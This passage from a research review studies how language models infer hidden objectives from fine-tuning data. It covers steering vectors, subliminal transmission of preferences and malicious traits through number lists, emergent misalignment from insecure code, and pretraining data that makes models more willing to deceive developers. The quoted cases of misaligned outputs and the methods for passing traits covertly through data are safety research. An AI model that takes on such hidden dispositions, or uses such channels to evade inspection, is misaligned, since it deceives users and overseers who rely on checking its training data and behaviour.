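Here ΔW is the adapter's change to a weight matrix, z is the matrix's input for a particular prompt, and μ is the average of z over many prompts. Keeping only the constant part, ΔWμ, preserved an average of 85% of the adapter's gains across 18 language models on the 17 tasks. The researchers also trained one vector per layer from scratch, which gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 adapter and 62.0% for the original models.

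The constant part was enough for most of the gain, but it was not always necessary. The remainder alone kept 61% of the gain, or up to 84% with other methods of removing the constant part.

Most of these tasks drew on skills the models already had from pretraining, so it is not very surprising that adding a constant vector was enough. Arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher or a lookup table, are more like a hidden function with a meaningless name. For these rules, the constant part kept 74% of the gain, compared with 92% for simple operations such as returning the last word of the input. Even so, a vector trained from scratch learned the arbitrary rules as well as an adapter did, so a vector's success does not prove that the model already had the knowledge. It is better evidence when the vector also works on inputs that were not in the training data, which is how Gröger and colleagues distinguish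 an existing capacity from a memorised one.

Saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B also show when the capacity appears. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a rank-8 adapter could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a vector in each layer worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for 38 to 41. The constant part of the early adapters produced none of the scripts on its own, so those adapters were not relying on a constant push. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, because the vectors began to work for most scripts only after further pretraining.

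The changes that examples in a prompt made to the activations depended more on the particular input than the adapter's did, and their average was almost perpendicular to the adapter's. Fine-tuning and in-context learning can therefore produce similar behaviour through different changes to the activations, which may partly explain why comparisons between them varied so much from task to task.

### One vector for gambling, another for insecure code

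Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to rank 1 in a single layer. The score on the risk questions was still perfect, and a model trained to write insecure code described that habit in 85% of its answers, compared with 82% for rank-32 adapters in every layer. The smaller adapter did somewhat worse only in the word game.

A rank-1 adapter can push along only one line, so it was more informative to fix the strength of the push as well. The researchers did this by replacing the adapter with a constant vector, and all the answers about risk still fitted the training. For insecure code, 76% of answers fitted with a vector extracted from the adapter, and 87% with one trained directly.

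Steering with a push of fixed strength does not always work. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning improvement that full fine-tuning gave Qwen-2.5-32B, but steering with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results. The push often had to be more than 50 times the normal size of the activations to have a noticeable effect, and the model then kept writing "Wait" and rechecking its work. Reasoning may need the push only at some tokens, whereas a preference for risk can apply all the time.

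Bozoukov and colleagues obtained vectors for risk and for insecure code in three ways each, and the two groups had little in common, with cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19. This is weak evidence on its own, because repeated runs on a single function also produced dissimilar vectors. Swapping the vectors is a better test. With a risk vector, only 18% to 22% of the model's answers described its code as insecure, and vectors from insecure code were no better at making a model call itself risk-seeking.

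The results fit better with the idea that the vector supplies the content, such as riskiness, and that the original model could already describe its own inclinations. If fine-tuning had instead created a general ability to describe oneself, that ability should have carried over from one subject to the other.

### Why many examples favour one shared change

Even if a suitable vector exists, the model could have memorised each example separately instead of learning that vector. The way gradient descent combines examples makes this less likely.

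The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of a real model. Each training example calls for a certain change to the weights, its gradient. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a common part, c, which is the same for all examples, and an idiosyncratic part, eᵢ, which points in a random direction of its own. For N examples, the total is

Nc + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N).

Over N examples, the common parts add up to N times the length of c. The idiosyncratic parts partly cancel, like steps in random directions, so their total grows only with the square root of N. If each idiosyncratic part is 20 times as long as the common part, the common part is barely noticeable in one example. With 400 examples, the two totals are equally long, because 20 × √400 = 400. With 10,000 examples, the common total is five times as long.

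In the Tokyo example, the common part would be a change that makes the model treat the code name more like Tokyo, which improves its answers to all the distance questions. An idiosyncratic part might improve only its answer about the distance to Santiago.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this effect explains why neural networks learn general patterns from data they could have memorised. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, work through a small case with four training examples. Each has one feature of its own, and all four share another. A model could predict the answers perfectly from either the separate features or the shared one. But the average gradient is four times as strong for the shared feature, so gradient descent ends with a weight of 0.8 on it and 0.2 on each of the others. On a fifth example, whose own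 feature never appeared in training, the model predicts −0.8 when the right answer is −1. If it had only memorised the first four, it would predict 0.

This argument has limits. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured the effect mainly in image classifiers. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that the reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training, when the model still gets most examples wrong. Chatterjee and Zielinski also point out that examples stop contributing to the gradient once the model has fitted them. The few remaining examples then dominate the gradient, and the model can end up memorising them. Finally, the examples' gradients have a common part only if a single change to the model helps with many examples, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

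Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using several update-size schedules, then scored how harmful its answers to other questions were. With at least 200 test questions, no run both fitted the training data better than another run and scored as less harmful by more than about 4 points out of 100. They may not have tried the right schedules, but the broad solution was hard to avoid.

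### Filling in a missing fact

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for a very small transformer. Their training data gives everyone's home city but only some people's language, and the model has to supply the missing languages. This is easier than identifying a hidden city, because the data directly shows that some people who live in Paris speak French. But the simpler task allows an exact account of why a model goes beyond its examples.

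The transformer has a single attention layer, in which an output weight matrix and a value weight matrix are multiplied together. Theorists often replace them with one combined matrix, since this does not change what the model can express. When Huang and colleagues trained both versions, each fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices got the missing languages right.

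Their first theorem explains the difference. With the attention pattern fixed, gradient descent pushes both versions towards the smallest solution that separates right answers from wrong ones by a set margin, but the measure of size differs. For the combined matrix, it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the product of two matrices, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

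A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose the model must store three known facts as 1s and is free to choose the fourth entry:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | ? |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0, because any other number adds to the sum of squares. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if the entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, because a 1 makes the columns for Alice and Raul identical, so one pattern describes them both. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore sets the entry to 1, which means that Raul speaks French.

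A second theorem says how strongly the model favours the right answer. With separate matrices, and under some technical conditions, the score of the right language exceeds that of any wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1),

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people in each city whose language the data gives and leaves out. If the data gives the language of one person in five, the lead is at least √(1/4), or 0.5. With the combined matrix, the right language has no lead at all over the other languages.

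This calculation doesn't depend on whether living in Paris is related to speaking French. If we replace "speaks French" with "codes in Java", the model fills the gap in the same way. Huang and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For real pairs of cities and languages, the models almost always ranked the right answer first. They also learned many arbitrary pairs, such as a profession and a colour, and applied them to new people.

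The results for arbitrary pairs varied a lot. In 10 of the 20 combinations of model and pairing, the expected answer had an average rank below 1, counting the top position as 0. Ranking the five colours first but in random order would give an average of 2, so some of the other results were little better than guessing. The tendency to link whatever occurs together may still help explain why training on right-leaning economics answers made GPT-4.1 slightly more likely to turn right at a fork in the road.

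A LoRA adapter is also a product of two matrices, but the same theorem can't fully explain its constant push, because Gröger and colleagues found the push without the product. When they trained the change to each weight matrix as one full matrix, the constant part made up 95% of what the change added, measured by squared length, compared with 90% for LoRA.

### Traces in unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds much the same vector everywhere, an observer should be able to detect it without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the opening tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the differences and converted the result into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only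 on lists of numbers, the top ten words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers then gave an AI agent these word lists, along with text the models wrote when the difference was amplified. After sending five prompts of its own, the agent identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

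Minder and colleagues tested the vector's effect by taking three models trained on false facts and resetting their activations along this direction to the original model's values. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore see the constant shift as overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share.

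Adding just one ordinary web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent generally failed. The extra text also sometimes made the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

This limits how far the steering-vector results apply. The experiments on cities, functions and risk used narrow data in which all the examples pointed the same way. When a developer deletes a dangerous fact from a training set, however, the remaining evidence is spread thinly through varied text, and a constant vector may be a poor description of what a model learns from it.

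### Which prompts and layers spread the change

A shared push affects some prompts more than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers after two Qwen models were trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. Using only the activations that each question produced before this training, they accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in the answers' scores.

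Fine-tuning shifted the activations for the test questions in much the same directions as those for the training prompts. The shifts matched more closely for questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. The similarities a model already represents therefore seem to influence where a new habit appears, although at least half of the variation in harm remained unexplained.

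It also matters which layers the training changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, in some runs changing only three consecutive layers. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking and DIY. Some models had learned the habit better than others, so they compared them by fitting a line:

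Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = constant + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and β measures how quickly the habit grows on other subjects as it grows on the training subject. For a habit trained on medicine and measured on DIY, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Training the first layers gave the higher β in 48 of 50 comparisons. Changing the rank of the adapters or penalising large weights affected β much less, so a smaller adapter does not necessarily produce a narrower habit.

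Flattery spread about equally whether training changed the first layers or the last, although early changes might be expected to spread further because more of the model comes after them. When Mukherjee and colleagues added steering vectors to Qwen2.5-14B, the vectors produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, and β showed no consistent trend with depth. The researchers do not yet know why the depth of a weight change affects how far unsafe advice spreads when the depth of a steering vector does not.

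## Can a model take on an objective without inferring it from the evidence?

The explanations so far assume that a model infers an objective by combining many examples, none of which reveals it alone. The model could learn the same behaviour in three other ways. A single example may reveal the objective on its own. Another model that already has the objective may have written the examples and left traces in them that only a close copy of that model can pick up. Or the model may have read a description of someone with that objective and recognised them in the examples.

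### How much one example reveals

One training example in *Connecting the Dots* gives the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 km. Allowing for the added error and rounding, the true distance is between 11,550 and 12,050 km, which puts the city in a ring covering about 4% of the Earth's surface. The ring includes both Paris and London, since London is about 25 km farther from Santiago than Paris is. A distance from a second known city gives another ring, which typically crosses the first in two places, and a third distance usually shows which crossing is correct.

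How useful an example is depends on how much it reveals compared with how much there is to learn. If the hidden place could be anywhere on Earth, one distance to it gives about 5 bits of information, and picking out one of 1,000 cities takes about 10. A choice between a gamble and a sure reward gives at most 1 bit, but the model needs only 1 bit to learn whether it seeks or avoids risk.

The table shows roughly how many examples an ideal reasoner would need.

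| Hidden variable | Information needed | Information in one example | Fewest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking or risk-averse | 1 bit | Up to 1 bit | 1 |
| One of 1,000 cities | 10 bits | About 5 bits | 2, usually a few more |
| Whether a shopper likes or dislikes each of five attributes | 5 bits | Up to 1 bit | 5, usually many more |
| Eight hidden switches | 8 bits | Up to 1 bit | 8 |
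| A coin's bias, 0.7 or 0.8 | 1 bit | About 0.01 bits | 122 for 90% accuracy |

The model may therefore need to pool almost no information across the risky choices. The first few could push it towards gambling, and the rest could push it the same way. This is plausible because, as Wang and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had trained steering vectors on as little as one example. The size of a training set doesn't show how much pooling is needed, because the researchers in the hidden-cities experiment did not test how few examples would have been enough.

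A simple test would be to train copies of the model on one, ten or a hundred different risky choices, repeating the choices as needed to keep the number of updates the same. If one choice is enough to make the model call itself risk-seeking, it did not need to combine evidence from different examples. An experimenter could also make combining examples necessary by giving every choice a second explanation. In half of the examples, the gamble might also pay more on average, and in the other half it might pay less but support a charity. Greed would explain the first half and generosity the second, but a taste for risk would be the simplest explanation for all the examples together.

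The shoppers with random tastes already come close to this. A single choice can suggest the opposite of what a shopper likes, as Macbeth's choice of condo showed. A model that relied on single choices would often get the weights wrong, so GPT-4o's close match to the true weights is good evidence that it pooled information across choices.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main experiment has four steps:

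1. Tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and throw out any answer that contains a visible reference to owls.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists, without mentioning owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, and the share naming whales rose from 0.6% to 48.1%. For cats, it rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, owls rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, but the other four animals stayed below 1%. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points for owls in Qwen. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect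 as brittle.

The same method can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless preferences for animals. When instructions made the teacher malicious, 29.5% of the Qwen student's answers were malicious, compared with none before training.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) count subliminal learning as a form of out-of-context reasoning because the love of owls is a latent variable. It differs from the City 50337 case in how the examples lead to the conclusion. A person can use a globe to work out the city's location from its distances to other cities, but knowing about owls doesn't help anyone detect a love of owls in a list of numbers.

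Liu and colleagues measure the signal in each list with a quantity they call the preference gap:

gap = log p(list | owl prompt) − average log p(list | neutral prompts).

The average gap over the teacher's lists equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output and the model's output under neutral prompts. This measure of difference is above zero whenever the owl prompt changes the numbers at all. The lists are therefore slightly more typical of a model told to love owls. Training a student to produce them without the prompt pushes it towards behaving as if it had the prompt.

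Each list moves the student only slightly, and at the start of training, a list's gap correlated only weakly (.05 to .27) with how far one update on that list moved the student towards the trait. Liu and colleagues then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the trait was .77 to .85. Weak signals add up here over many examples, so a gradual build-up is not proof that a model has inferred anything from the examples' meaning.

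The numbers could have a faint meaning. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken connections based on meaning, but it made the transferred preference 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that much of the transfer comes from accidental connections in the weights, although meaning may also contribute.

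### Why the teacher and student must match

If the connections are accidents of one model's weights, a different model should not be able to use them. Liu and colleagues had three models act as owl-loving teachers and write 40,000 lists each. Each student trained on the 10,000 of a teacher's lists that had the largest gaps when the student itself scored them, which gave it the best chance of picking up the preference. The table shows how often the students named owls.

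| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The preference clearly transferred only when the teacher and student were the same model. The other students still predicted the next token correctly at least 96% of the time, so they had learned the lists. Malicious behaviour showed the same pattern in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama barely picked it up even when the teacher was also Llama.

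A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ_T. For any input, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small step towards matching those outputs changes by

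Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If Δ_T was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will, to a first approximation, either increase its own preference for owls or leave it unchanged. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square and could have either sign.

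*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a version of this result for a network with separate outputs for its task and for passing on the signal. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses, the guarantee covers only the first training step, but a student takes thousands.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first training step, using small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

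On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from every update, digit recognition fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student therefore learned most of what it knew about digits from a very small but persistent alignment.

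The calculation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but an instruction to love owls doesn't change them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. The vector makes the model talk about owls and also changes which numbers it writes. The student learns the vector from the numbers, so it also picks up the love of owls. A different model represents owls with a different vector, which affects its numbers differently.

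When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from a teacher while it wrote its number lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The vector's effect on the original model also predicted which preferences would transfer. Adding it to that model produced no preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer these animals from numbers either.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree in part. Their students learned something like a steering vector when the experimenters had added one to the teacher, but not when the teacher had only received an instruction. They compared the instructed teacher's students with a vector taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the vector the instruction produces. But they also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on the instructed teacher's numbers, so the choice of vector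 cannot explain the whole disagreement.

Subliminal learning cannot explain the main results on cities, coins or shoppers, because no model with the relevant trait produced the answers. The experimenters calculated the distances from coordinates and the shoppers' choices from a formula. Subliminal learning is a more serious possibility when a developer trains one model on text that another model wrote.

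### Recognising a character from a description

A model may also have read about an objective long before it sees any examples of it. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation, such as concluding that it rained after seeing a wet lawn. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson tested whether models can do this with explanations from their training data.

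In one experiment, researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbots but contained no examples of their behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers put replies in a chatbot's style into the conversation, as if the model had written them, and then asked the model for its name and how it behaves. With no such replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more replies in Pangolin's style (German), it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl less than 1% of the time. It failed to recognise the other two chatbots, and replies in Axolotl's style (full of vowels) made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did not reliably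 recognise any of the three.

The second experiment is closer to learning an objective, because it had no examples in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds of 50 answers each. The share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30% to 40% in the first round's answers to more than 90% in the last round's. The model already trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words in its own answers after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven. Training on the descriptions made no clear difference for GPT-4o mini.

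If GPT-4o had learned faster because it recognised Axolotl, we would expect it to call itself Axolotl more often. It did so after the first two rounds, but then the rate mostly fell, and from the sixth round it was below its starting level. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on new data. The comparison also needs a better control, because the other model had no preliminary fine-tuning. That fine-tuning made answers shorter and might have affected the later rounds in other ways. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin and Albatross, but not Axolotl, would show whether the content of the descriptions mattered.

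A more direct test would describe a habit that the examples never show. Suppose Axolotl is also described as always recommending tea over coffee. If a model trained only on answers full of vowels then starts to recommend tea, it must have connected the examples with the description, because the examples contain no evidence about tea.

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of gamblers, conservatives and people who write careless code, so a model may recognise any of them from a few examples. A model also relies on what it has read about Paris to identify the city from its distances to other cities. But no text describes Macbeth's random preferences among condos, so a model has to learn them from his choices.

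### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows whether we would expect a model to take on the objective under each explanation.

| Explanation | Different base model | Same examples in a prompt | Shuffled answers | No prior descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It combines many examples | Yes | If it can combine them there | No | Yes |
| One example is enough | Yes | Yes, with very few | No | Yes |
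| A matching teacher left traces | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| It recognises a described character | If the new model knows the description | Yes | No | No |

Changing the base model is the best test for subliminal learning. Training on risky choices changed how both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 described themselves (Bozoukov et al.; Wang et al.). Several unrelated models have also learned hidden cities, functions or switches. However, transfer between models does not prove that a person could find the objective in the data.

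*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that the selection of training examples can pass a trait to different models. Using a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues, the researchers started with ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to be flattering or misaligned strengthened a small model's preference for the chosen answer, then used the scores to select pairs for training. All five student models trained on the selected pairs picked up the intended trait, including four unrelated to the scoring model.

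**Putting the examples in a prompt** is most informative when the model identifies the objective, because this shows that it can find the objective in the text. GPT-4.1 partly did so with five left-leaning economics answers. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues could not detect the hidden preference this way or by asking another model to judge the data. But a failure doesn't show that the signal is subliminal, since GPT-3.5 also failed to identify cities from examples in its prompt.

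An experimenter can test whether the evidence matters by randomly reassigning which option the chooser picked. The examples then keep their topic and style but no longer favour any objective. A model that still changes its attitudes must be responding to something else, such as the wording or the extra training.

Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the lists of numbers in Cloud and colleagues' experiments destroyed the signal, so the order must matter. If owl-loving teachers had simply produced certain numbers more often, shuffling would have left the evidence intact. The evidence on rewording is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which paraphrasing removed the signal, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a preference survived faithful paraphrases and even text that contradicted it.

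**Removing prior descriptions** is much more expensive, because it requires training a model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They filtered most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, from the training data and replaced it with other text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers.

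| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1% of the text and described situations like those in the main questions, but not like those in the separate set. The stories of well-behaved AI still had the intended effect on both sets of questions. Descriptions can therefore give a model a disposition without any fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour.

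This does not show whether fine-tuning on examples depends on such descriptions. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered models on the same narrow set of misaligned actions and comparing how far the behaviour spreads. If it spreads much less in the filtered model, the examples mainly helped the unfiltered model identify a character already described in its training data.

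## How does the ability change with model size and training?

The larger model did better in the main comparison on hidden facts, but the two models also differed in ways other than size. Models with about 10 billion parameters are already large enough to pick up dispositions such as a taste for risk. Training may matter as much as size. Longer training can turn a narrow habit into a broad one, and varied training may favour goals that help in every kind of task.

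### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them, leaving out Functions because of the cost. With the same training data and settings, GPT-4 did better on the test questions in all four tasks. If anything, the settings favoured GPT-3.5, since the researchers had chosen them by testing only that model.

GPT-4 fit the training task better than GPT-3.5 only on Locations, where the typical error in its distances was about 180 km rather than 280 km. On Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, it predicted new training examples no better, so a closer fit can't explain why it answered the other questions better.

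GPT-4 may have extracted more information about the hidden variable than GPT-3.5 did from the same examples, or it may have used the information better. The Coins results are consistent with both explanations. GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones and GPT-3.5 could not, even though the two models predicted flips equally well. But GPT-4 was no better at telling whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's advantage on Coins to stronger general reasoning.

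Telling both models the hidden value and asking the same questions could separate the explanations. A model that can't pick out a French dish when told the city is Paris will fail the food question even if it has identified City 50337. The study partly controlled for this by using only foods whose country GPT-3.5 could name.

Sorting the models by how strongly they preferred 0.8 correctly classified all eight GPT-4 models and 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4 had retained more information about the coins, because a method that is right 22 times out of 24 has about a 50% chance of sorting eight models without a mistake.

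Treutlein and colleagues concluded only that the ability may improve with scale, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, and either difference could affect the results. They also tested two sizes of Llama 3, but that experiment shows only that 8 billion parameters are enough to learn the eight hidden switches when the training set is large.

A cleaner test would use many model sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same text. Experimenters would tune the fine-tuning settings separately for each size and compare the models once they fitted the training task equally well. They would also need several pretraining runs per size, because a single model of each size could easily give a misleading trend. Yang and Park's models were all the same size and still scored very differently on the same test.

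### Small models and simple preferences

Size seems to matter less for learning preferences from choices. GPT-4o-mini reported the weights behind its choices about as accurately as GPT-4o did, both before and after practice. Its choices also matched the shoppers' true weights slightly more closely than GPT-4o's did.

Much smaller models can learn and report a general attitude to risk. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B both learned to gamble and then described themselves as risk-seeking. They might not have been able to learn a hundred sets of shoppers' weights, which is a much harder task.

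The same two OpenAI models did differ at recognising a chatbot from a description. GPT-4o recognised one of the three chatbots, and GPT-4o mini recognised none. This task required connecting two bodies of text the model had seen at different times, which may be harder than reporting a preference that already guides its choices. One success out of three is too little evidence to be sure of the difference.

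Newer models don't always do better. Gemma 4 31B is more recent than Qwen3-32B and about the same size, but its reports stayed poor in some runs of Atkinson and colleagues' experiments. The results also depended heavily on the training settings, so using the same settings for every model could make a poor learning rate look like an effect of size.

### Broad misalignment from 4 to 671 billion parameters

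Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment over a much wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families on 5,400 coding examples with security flaws. They then gave each model the beginnings of 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

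Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, the researchers also trained a control copy of each model on secure code and calculated

gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code.

A positive gap means the insecure code did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning. For example, when completing the sentence about betrayal, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

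Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly all the open models with two random seeds and called the misalignment consistent only if the gap was statistically significant with both. This precaution is sensible because, with 23 combinations of model and seed, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. In one run of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the gap was significant in the opposite direction, so the insecure code appeared to make the model safer.

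Five of the 12 open models became significantly more misaligned with at least one seed:

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | One seed |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | One seed |
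| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | One seed |

The two consistent cases both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the average gap was 0.67. This calculation includes GPT-4o, using an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for its size.

The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker than it looks. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with its first seed (p = .051), and a slightly stronger result would have made it a third consistent case. The correlation with model size also depends heavily on a few large models. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, it is only about 0.3, based on the published gaps. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the same size, but the base version, which has not been trained as an assistant, had half the average gap.

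Comparing models within the same family removes some of these differences, and the gap still usually grows with size. For Qwen3's instruction-trained models, it averaged 0.0 at 4 billion parameters, 0.3 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. For the Llama 3.1 base models, it was 0.1 at 8 billion and 1.5 at 70 billion. Llama's instruction-trained models are an exception, with gaps of 0.2 at 8 billion and 0.0 at 70 billion, although the 70-billion model is from a later release.

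The researchers repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. But this time all 12 open models became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters, so there was no minimum size. Many of the test sentences, like the medical training, are about harm and safety. The test may therefore partly measure how well each model learned the training task, and larger models may have learned it better.

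Earlier studies were less clear. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Dickson and colleagues found the opposite trend in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less misaligned, though not significantly (p = .07). Chua and colleagues found that medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned in about 42% of answers and the 8-billion-parameter version in at most 9%, while insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B. If insecure code rarely causes broad misalignment below 200 billion parameters, a study limited to small models would mostly measure noise.

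### Why misalignment is an indirect measure of inference

A model trained on insecure code can recognize its own coding habit without becoming broadly harmful. Bozoukov and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on insecure code, and it described this habit in more than 80% of its answers, although it is far smaller than the models with consistent misalignment. Recognizing the habit therefore seems to require a much smaller model than making threats in unrelated contexts does.

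It is also unclear what a model should infer from insecure code. The identity of City 50337 has one correct answer, Paris, but insecure code could come from a malicious programmer, a careless one or someone preparing exercises for a security course. A model that inferred only that it should write bad code would fit every example and still behave normally outside coding. Better inference could therefore make a larger model either more or less misaligned, depending on which explanation it infers.

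Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 between their starting score and the change. If larger models tend to start out better aligned, their scores have more room to drop. Comparing each model's insecure-code copy with its secure-code copy seems to have corrected for this, because the starting score did not reliably predict the gap between the two (correlation −0.15, p = .50).

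### Learning the task first

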